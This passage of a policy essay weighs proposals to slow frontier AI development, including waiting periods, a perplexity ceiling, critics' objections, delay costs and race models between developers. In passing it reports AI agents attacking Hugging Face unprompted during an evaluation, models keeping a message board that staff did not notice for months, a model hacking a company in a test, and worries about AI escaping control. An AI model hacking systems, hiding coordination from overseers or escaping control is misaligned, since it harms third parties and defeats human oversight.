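| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days | 2.1 to 1.8 |
| No useful work during the wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | 2.0 to 1.7 |

According to METR's central figures, AI had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. More than one new model contributed to that increase, so the gain from a single model is probably in the upper rows of the table, where waiting delays the company by a few weeks at most. The delay would grow as each new model took over more of the research. That suits Amodei's purpose, because he considers that situation dangerous. But the calculation assumes that research speed limits a company's progress. If the company is instead waiting for a long training run to finish, it loses even less time.

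Lifland's team modelled the effect in more detail. They assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delayed them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These figures are medians of wide ranges. Lifland wants a longer wait.

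Amodei's rule covers models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by releasing many small improvements internally and arguing that none was significant. To prevent this, the regulator would need to assess the combined improvement since the last waiting period.

It is also uncertain how useful the time for studying a model would be. OpenAI's models had their message board for months before anyone at the company noticed. Staff might have found it during a 90-day wait, but would have been much less likely to find it in two weeks. Amodei allows for this by letting a qualified agency extend the period substantially.

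### OpenAI's ceiling on superintelligence

Under Amodei's thresholds, a developer may keep going as long as safety keeps up. Altman and Brockman doubt that this will always be enough. They think even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. People might be unable to judge its advice or notice that they no longer made the important decisions. OpenAI's essay therefore adds a limit on capability itself.

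In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman writes that monitorability and alignment will limit progress in the immediate term. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI wants the first capability threshold to depend mainly on it because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. Altman expects the ceiling to matter later, when society would decide how much smarter than people AI should become. He calls this a high-level idea and admits that, as someone who loves technological acceleration, he would not naturally be excited about it.

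The proposed measure, perplexity, is easier to define than intelligence. A model reads a passage and gives each token a probability before seeing it. Perplexity is 1 divided by the average (geometric mean) of these probabilities. Lower scores are better, and a score of 4 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage a total probability of 2^-100, but one divides it into 50 tokens and the other into 100. Their perplexities are 2^(100/50) = 4 and 2^(100/100) = 2, even though they predict the passage equally well. Companies could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character. They would also need to agree on test passages that no model had seen in training.

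OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged the problem of comparison. He also accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI has promised to publish its own scores over time, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from its internal code. No point on the perplexity scale corresponds to human intelligence. Even language models that fail at tasks most people find easy already predict text better than people do. Perplexity could help show that a new model is a large step beyond the last one, but society cannot use it to decide how far above people to set the ceiling.

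Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. The two plans differ most over who should set the rules. Diario TI observes that OpenAI's plan relies on standards agreed among companies, gives governments no specific role, and doesn't say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Amodei wants a law because he doesn't think anyone should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

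### What companies have delayed

Companies have already held back training, internal use and releases. Anthropic kept its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote on X in October that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. On 28 September, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

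Besides the six-week delay to pretraining, Anthropic announced three measures on 30 November. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Anthropic also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect and prevent misuse.

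The training delay is partly for security. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters that make it harder to steal a model's weights (its trained parameters), and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company first moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It is also replacing some outside software and improving its training data to make models better aligned.

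Other work has continued. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research will continue during the delay. Safety and security work is exempt from the 14-day wait and can begin as soon as the company approves a model for internal use. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays" but adds that Anthropic updated its top models, Mythos and Fable, in recent months. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

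### Are the delays too small to matter?

Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check its delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date, they will not see training begin, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because the company also decides what counts as safety research and what counts as work on capabilities. Many projects are hard to classify. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for building the next model.

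The blog also found that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, which said the company had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights. So the delay was not entirely new when Amodei announced it. But the prospectus also makes the delay more credible, since false statements to investors carry legal risks, and the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The rise in the company's shares on 30 November is weak evidence of the cost, because MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy.

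Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the size of a six-week delay, because they measure different things. Amodei compares it with the gaps between American companies, which are rarely more than a few months, and calls it very substantial. A company with a three-month lead gives up about half of it by waiting six weeks. Lifland's model predicts how long the delay will put off dangerous capabilities, and the result is only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the later training run can start with better methods and make up much of the lost time.

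Lifland's figure also doesn't capture everything the delay is for. If Anthropic trains a model before it has secured its computers, a thief may copy the weights, and later security improvements cannot undo the theft. Waiting until the computers are secure avoids this risk, even if the model arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. The six weeks are therefore better evidence of stronger security than of slower AI progress.

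Amodei also replies that voluntary steps can spread. He describes a "race to the top" in which responsible practices attract talented recruits to Anthropic, some of them tell the rivals they turned down why they chose it, and those rivals then copy the practices. OpenAI's decision to follow Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits this account. Rivals have less reason to copy a delay, because a company gains when a competitor waits. Amodei admits that his approach works best for a company in the lead, and that staying ahead also accelerates the field. He does not offer voluntary measures as a substitute for law. They can show that a 14-day wait is workable, but they don't bind a company that refuses to wait.

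### Would a year or two be enough?

Lifland supports several of Amodei's principles but thinks they are aimed at too short a delay. In his view, making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. He would resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

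thezvi doubts the premise beneath the timetable. Amodei believes that careful companies can make the risks very small, but thezvi finds this asserted rather than argued. He also wants Amodei to separate his objections to a pause. If the trouble is only that China would continue, then a pause that included China would be acceptable, and Amodei should say so. If he would reject even that, he needs to defend the view on his other grounds, which are AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

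Amodei replies that he would stop if he came to think safe development was impossible. That depends on him recognising the danger in time, which is one of the things his critics doubt. His case for slowing down does not require certainty that a year or two will be enough, because even modest progress on alignment is worth having if the only alternative is to continue at full speed. His case is much weaker if the alternative is an enforceable international pause. It then depends on how much more researchers would learn by building new models than by studying existing ones.

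### Who would restrain the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks the regulator is its single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He adds that rules only large companies can afford to follow would help those companies keep out rivals.

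He warns that officials who can block training and internal use could not only be too cautious but also favour one company over another, demand political concessions in exchange for approval, or let a dangerous military project continue while they stop its civilian competitors. They would also learn a great deal about unreleased systems.

Amodei partly addresses this by calling for decisions to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot make arbitrary judgments in secret. If Congress also required written reasons and let companies appeal to a court, a regulator could less easily punish a company without grounds. These safeguards are weaker against wrongful approval, because the company that benefits will not appeal and the public may never hear of the model. Independent evaluators could help prevent wrongful approvals if they can report to Congress or the public as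 well as to the agency.

His principles also differ in how much trust in the agency they require. To enforce a fixed waiting period, officials need to establish only when training ended and how the company used the model. To apply a capability threshold, they must judge whether safeguards are good enough, which experts disagree about. Congress could leave less room for abuse by relying more on fixed waits, but the agency would then be less able to respond to an unusually dangerous model. If the agency can extend a wait substantially, it regains discretion, unless the law sets a maximum or makes it justify each extension.

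Lifland expects judgments to be contested under any process but still thinks the government should have the power to block models. Without that power, the same decisions would fall to companies that profit from going ahead.

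## The case against a slowdown

People oppose a slowdown for different reasons. President Trump fears losing the American lead over China. Others think that companies can handle the risks under existing law, that too much would be lost by waiting, or that the danger is overstated. Many also suspect that the companies asking for rules would profit from them. Several of these critics accept that a company should slow down when its own models are unsafe, and object only to a coordinated or compulsory slowdown.

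### Trump: the United States must stay ahead of China

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his first essay, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He also thought winning would help address the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026).

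The country with the best AI might gain a stronger army, faster science and a larger economy, and could then set terms for other countries. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the most powerful systems would have whatever safeguards the Chinese government chose, so Americans would be less secure and the danger would remain. A further argument, which Trump has not made, is that a lead matters more as AI speeds up AI research, because each month of lead then represents more progress.

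He also thinks the government already has the powers it needs. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, he claims "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies. His administration used such a power in June 2026, when it blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* points out that officials had to rely on export control law because no AI safety statute existed. The episode shows that a president can stop a model in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that he could restrain training or internal use at an American company, since export controls mainly govern what foreigners may receive.

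Trump does not reject every rule. On 20 November he said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "some joint guardrails", but gave no specifics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). But he has called fears of AI "a hoax", and on 4 December he repeated to reporters that whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins, AiF's *Трамп назвал микрочип самым мощным оружием в мире* reports.

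Trump's argument assumes that the country that wins the AI race will control what it builds. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can yet control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first does not win anything. Amodei accepts much of the rest of the argument, and would also keep advanced chips from China. He and Trump differ mainly over how much of its lead the United States should give up for safety.

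### Huang and Sacks: existing law is enough

Jensen Huang led Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, until he resigned in November 2026. At a conference in September, he argued that safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one. He said that people can control AI systems because people build them, and that a company that doubts its product should not release it (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026)). He sees no need to choose between speed and safety, and thinks developers who start to lose control of a system should stop and fix it.

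In an interview covered by Roach (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, Huang said that if a laboratory cannot test its models safely, "we have to shut the labs down". He also said that companies could face civil and criminal liability for rogue agents, and called the leading laboratories' talk of their own fears a "distraction".

David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's AI czar and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In a post on 13 September, he answered Amodei and Altman with "go ahead", writing that they set the pace of frontier AI and so need nobody's permission to slow down. He argued that they would face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and that customers already avoid unpredictable models. A voluntary slowdown, he added, would also leave time for a better conversation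 about regulation. He objects to companies making their restraint conditional on getting the rules they prefer. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes the post at length.

Sacks particularly dislikes the idea of an industry-funded regulator that would test models before release. In August he called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account, also shows that he takes some risks seriously. In May 2025 he called loss of control a legitimate worry that people had exaggerated beyond the evidence. More recently he said his biggest worry is a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject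 human instructions.

Liability gives a company a reason to take care before anything goes wrong. If it must pay for all the damage from an accident, its expected cost is the damage multiplied by the probability of the accident, and it gains from any precaution that costs less than the amount it takes off that figure. But a company cannot pay more than its assets, so one worth $100 billion that risks $500 billion of damage has only a fifth of the incentive it should. The same problem applies to the botnet Amodei fears, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Congress could narrow the gap by requiring insurance, but that would take a new law.

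Existing law also covers some incidents poorly. Product liability mainly applies to goods a company has supplied to others, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence. Prosecution would be harder, because the main American anti-hacking statute generally requires intent, and Amodei stresses that nobody asked the agents to attack. Fraud law applies to a company that knowingly misleads customers or investors about safety, but not to one that is unaware of what its agents are doing.

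The European Union is about to test part of Sacks's approach. Strict product-liability rules start there on 9 December 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under strict liability, an injured person must show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The EU also has its AI Act, so this will not test whether liability is enough by itself. Amodei would keep liability too, and disagrees with Sacks only about whether it should be used alone.

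### Zuckerberg: each company should set its own pace

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed an industry-wide slowdown on 15 September. He wrote that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, because users will not want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm. He gave the example of Meta's Muse model, which the company held back for several months without asking its rivals to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He wants more independent evaluators, from more varied backgrounds. He also worries about concentrated power, and wants the benefits of AI spread beyond a handful of companies and governments.

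The Muse delay shows that a company will sometimes wait when waiting improves its product. Zuckerberg has since said he wanted to get the privacy and security right and make Muse "a better product for people", as Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision* reports. Customers notice privacy and security faults and punish the company for them. They have much less influence over a model that misbehaves inside the company or harms somebody else, as Muse did when it hacked a company during a test.

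Restraint by one company also leaves everyone exposed to the least careful developer. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 per cent. If the most careful company stopped work completely, the chance would fall only to 7.8 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever several companies can cause the same harm, and it applies equally to Sacks's advice to go ahead alone.

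Another of Zuckerberg's proposals comes closer to a slowdown. Meta has committed to using most of its computing power for products that serve people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and he says other laboratories can do the same. This resembles Lifland's cap on research compute, but it limits the share of compute used for research, not the amount. If Meta used 40 per cent of its compute for research and kept that share while doubling its total compute, it would double its research compute without breaking its commitment.

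### What would a delay cost?

ITIF's objection that a ban would hold back medicine and growth is hard to weigh without numbers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the danger widely known, gives some in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people alive today. Because most of them will die within decades anyway, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

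In his simplest calculation, a person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well and ends ageing, that person faces a healthy young adult's yearly risk of death indefinitely, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it then raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40, where *P* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *P* below about 97 per cent.

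That result compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it is an argument against a permanent ban. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will want a much lower risk. A temporary delay requires a different comparison. About 62 million people die each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would lose 62 million lives, while extinction would kill about eight billion people. By the test of *r* × *L* > *C*, the delay saves lives overall if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, 0.08 points is enough.

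Amodei expects far more than that from an extra year or two of alignment work. If he is even roughly right, the delay is worth the lives lost because of it, but not if the extra time produces no safety progress. In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to move quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

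The economic cost is also uncertain. If a one-year delay pushes back all future gains by a year, the total loss is about one year of the eventual gain. In 2023 Goldman Sachs economists estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7 per cent over ten years, which implies that a year's delay would cost roughly $8 trillion. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu put the ten-year gain in American productivity at no more than about 0.7 per cent. Both estimates predate today's models, and a frontier slowdown would leave existing AI in use. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with" (PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*). Near-term losses would therefore be much smaller than the headline gains suggest, and the largest losses would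 come from delaying discoveries that only future models could make.

### Is runaway AI a realistic danger?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is likely to spread slowly enough for society to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity, which was transformative but spread slowly. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Better AI methods likewise have to be turned into useful products, and people must then learn to rely on them. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

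Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A very capable system can do great damage only if it has access to money, machines or networks, and its owners can restrict that access. They can monitor the system, limit its permissions and use ordinary cybersecurity, even if they have not solved alignment.

Some opponents of a slowdown still support regulation, including incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and other measures that help society absorb shocks. They oppose using licensing or limits on open-weight models to keep powerful AI in few hands, because this concentrates power and leaves fewer people able to build defences.

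Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption fits hospitals and banks better than AI companies, which can give a new model to their own researchers as soon as training ends. The July attack also showed that restrictions on access can fail. The two could fairly reply that OpenAI supervised its agents badly and that better ordinary controls would have caught them.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with supporters of a slowdown more than the two sides' forecasts suggest. In November 2025, they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen. All five agreed that alignment is unsolved, that auditing and transparency help, and that governments should watch for rapid AI progress that is driven by AI and kept secret.

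Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, has a different objection. He thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world and cannot plan well, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He expects future systems to need another design, and thinks engineers can build safeguards into it. LeCun accepts rules for particular uses of AI but opposes regulating research and development. In November 2025 he accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies in order to regulate open models out of existence.

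The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares many of LeCun's doubts about language models but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about law. He thinks unreliable systems need regulation because companies sell them before they work properly. He signed the 2023 pause letter and has long argued for an agency that would review AI products before release. In a *New York Times* essay of September 2025, he argued that OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed and that larger models alone would not lead to superintelligence. In February 2026 he warned people not to use OpenClaw, a popular AI agent with broad access to its user's computer, because it was so insecure.

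METR found that Anthropic's models improved faster after October 2025, which counts against the view that language models were about to stall, though the finding covers only tasks that are easy to check. LeCun and Marcus could still be right that such models will never reach general intelligence. That would make superintelligence less likely soon, but it would not make present agents safe, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human-level intelligence.

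### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the security company Surfshark, calls the existential threat from AI "fictional" and says that warnings about it can be a "marketing move" that distracts from scams and intimidation. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, which quotes him, also mentions deepfake fraud, privacy and the environmental damage from data centres. Surfshark sells protection against some of these harms, but they are real and people are already suffering from them.

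*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments on whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. The 10,800 participants, in the United States and Britain, read headlines about catastrophic risk, present harms or the benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

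The experiments don't rule out distraction in Congress, because committee time is scarce and passing several laws at once is harder than a reader worrying about several things at once. But some measures would help with both kinds of harm. Incident reporting, for example, would cover fraud by AI agents as well as attempts to escape control.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

On 14 September, Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about frontier companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He named no company and did not explain what they might gain, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*. He did not dismiss the risks, and wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China. On a podcast that week, he told the companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". He also complained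 that businesses could not get the tools to defend themselves against new AI hacking capabilities.

Other critics argue that the leading companies might benefit from the rules. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, auditors and security staff whatever its size. If these cost $20 million a year, they take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. The smaller company may give up or sell itself to a larger one.

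Open-weight developers have an additional problem because they cannot monitor everyone who runs a model or recall it once people have downloaded it. A rule that requires either would in effect ban them from publishing weights, even if they could afford the paperwork. Townhall's *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) argues that any central gatekeeper would make open development impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic would then face fewer of the cheap rivals that hold down their prices.

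A shared slowdown could also save the leading companies money. Mikhailov says training a frontier model costs billions of dollars. If every company trained new models less often, each could earn more from its existing ones without fear of being overtaken. The saving is especially attractive to a company about to go public, since investors look closely at spending.

Revenue thresholds largely resolve the concern about fixed costs. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei's November proposals would also primarily cover the most advanced developers and spare smaller businesses similar burdens, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). Thresholds help less with open-weight models, because a small company may build its product on a model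 that a large developer can no longer publish.

His waiting period would also set back the leading companies most, because trailing companies could keep catching up while a leader waited to use its newest model for research. The waiting period is therefore a poor way to protect a lead, although a slowdown that held every company to the same pace could preserve their current ranking.

Large companies also disagree with one another. Nvidia and Meta can easily afford to comply with new rules, yet Huang and Zuckerberg opposed them. OpenAI itself opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024. But these companies' interests can conflict, since Nvidia sells more chips when more developers train models, and Meta competes with the laboratories that asked for rules. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Cohere, a smaller developer, objected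 to Anthropic's call for joint safety standards. Cohere's objection fits the charge of self-interest better.

Trump and Sacks make opposite assumptions about how regulation would affect the industry's leaders. Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly implemented. Sacks thinks the rules would protect the leaders from competition. Who gains depends largely on the details of the law, since a strict law could bankrupt the leaders and a lenient one could entrench them.

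### Motive and truth

Even if Amodei wanted rules only to protect Anthropic's profits, that would not make AI safe. The July attack happened regardless of why he wrote about it. Origo's *Nem látja a világvégét a mesterséges intelligencia miatt az Nvidia vezére* (2026) applies the same principle to the other side, observing that Nvidia's profits from the AI boom do not in themselves refute Huang's arguments. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Trump has raised the possibility of the United States buying a stake in Nvidia, so excluding everyone with an interest in the outcome would rule out most of the debate's leading figures.

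A speaker's motive matters more when outsiders have to take the speaker's word. Anyone can check Amodei's reasoning about a waiting period, but only Anthropic and a few evaluators can see how capable its unreleased models are. When a company would gain from being believed, readers have good reason to discount its private evidence and ask for outside assessments such as METR's.

What a company gives up also helps show its motives. In mid-September, TechRadar complained that none of the companies supporting Amodei had named a model it would delay. That was a fair criticism at the time, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks later and Anthropic postponed a training run in November. Both decisions could still be in the companies' commercial interest, because an unreliable model exposes its developer to lawsuits and a stolen one helps its rivals. Sacks would say this proves his point about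 incentives.

The charge of self-interest is most useful for judging the details of a law. A legislator who believes the warnings can still ask why a proposal covers open-weight models, who would pay the regulator, and whether a new company could afford to comply.

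## Would a slowdown hold? Rivals, verification and competition law

Trump and Amodei differ on how much the United States can safely slow AI development, which depends on what its rivals would do. If a careful developer slows down and a careless one overtakes it, everyone may be less safe. But if the rival also slows down, or is too far behind to catch up, the delay gives more time for safety work.

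### A race between two developers

Suppose two equally capable developers each choose whether to slow down or race. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each. When *C* is 1, catastrophe is as far below losing as winning is above it. If both slow down, each has an even chance of winning and there is no catastrophe. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent whether one or both race, because it depends on how careful the winner is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) chose this figure in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* after reviewing surveys of experts.

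A developer that races alone can therefore expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*.

| Choices | Payoffs when *C* = 1 | Payoffs when *C* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| One races, the other slows down | Racer 0.70, other −0.15 | Racer 0.25, other −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.275 each | −0.175 each |

When *C* is 1, each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would gain from slowing down together. Once *C* exceeds about 2.3, mutual slowing becomes stable, meaning that neither developer gains by abandoning it alone. But when *C* is 4, mutual racing is stable too, because a developer that slows alone does even worse, so each needs to trust the other to slow down.

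Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of two states. In their model, a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest if both are afraid enough of losing control. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

The gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs also matters. If the loser received 0.3, mutual slowing would be stable once *C* reached about 1.3. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" assumes the loser gets nothing. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that this assumption leaves the least room for agreement.

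Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. Once a race is under way, each developer expects its rival to keep racing even if it stops. In the right-hand column, where the rival races, a developer's expected loss from catastrophe is 0.60 whether or not it races too. Because the loss is the same either way, a worse catastrophe does not deter it from racing. Tan concludes that smaller disasters would not stop the race either, contrary to what the Harris brothers expect.

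This result depends on a second racer adding no danger. If each racer independently had a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk with two would be almost 28 per cent, and slowing down unilaterally would be better once *C* exceeded about 2.8. Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment, and sharing the winner's gains so that coming second is less of a loss.

### How a lead and inspections change the race

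Now suppose one developer is ahead and wins 90 per cent of the time if both race or both slow down. If the leader slows down alone, the follower overtakes it 30 per cent of the time, and there is a risk of catastrophe only when that happens. With *C* at 1 and the follower racing, the leader expects 0.655 from slowing down and 0.615 from racing, so it slows down. The follower expects 0.21 from racing against a leader that slows down and 0.10 from slowing down too, so it races.

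The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's plan assumes this situation, and that the situation ends when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it loses access to chips. In this example, either change could end it. The follower slows down if *C* rises above 3.4, or if its chance of overtaking falls below about 14 per cent while an agreement still leaves it a 10 per cent chance of winning.

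Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an earlier version of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI turns out safe. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

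Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d* and has safety level *s*. To win, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It gains nothing by cutting safety to win as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can therefore keep its safety level no higher than 0.3 at full enmity (*e* = 1), or 0.6 at half that, without giving the follower a reason to cut safety.

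Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows the race is close also knows that it could win by cutting safety slightly. Checking whether a rival has kept a promise is different from learning its capabilities. In the game between two equal developers, inspectors might catch one cheating early enough for the other to start racing too. How likely this must be to deter cheating depends on how much the developers fear catastrophe.

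| Perceived cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---:|
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 2.3 or more | None |

Inspections don't have to be perfect, but they should reveal as little as possible about how capable each side's models are. That is difficult for embedded evaluators, because they see both sides' models.

### How large is the American lead?

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average lag of about seven months, calculated by Epoch AI. Epoch has also put the lag of open-weight models at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

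These estimates compare different things. The open-weight figure uses the best open model from any country, so it can be smaller than the lag for China alone. The British figure covers one field, and a developer's lag can vary by field. Amodei gives an upper range, while Epoch's seven months is an average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months beforehand. ChinaTalk adds about two months to allow for this.

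Amodei accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He wants an extra year or two for alignment, so by his own figures there is little room. Suppose American companies have a nine-month lead and halve their speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. China catches up after 18 months, when the Americans have made nine months' progress and so delayed development by nine months. If China doesn't react, the lead alone cannot provide much more than the lower end of what Amodei wants.

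But Chinese progress may depend partly on American progress. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Chinese developers can distil American models, copy techniques that have already worked, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. If drafting meant that halving America's speed also cut China's by a quarter, China would take 36 months to catch up, and the Americans would gain 18 months of delay.

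The best estimate of how much Chinese developers gain by learning from American models comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap. If the lead grows by the same amount with each doubling of the compute advantage, halving American compute would shorten the 13-month lead by only a quarter, or a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute would reduce the lead but not eliminate it. Longer delays before release might preserve the lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

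The evidence on distillation is thin, however, and American companies are already trying to stop it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If they keep working, China will already have lost much of the benefit of following American companies, and an American slowdown will take less away from it. The defences are weakest in coding, the skill that matters most for automated AI research, because a model's actions remain visible there even when its reasoning is hidden.

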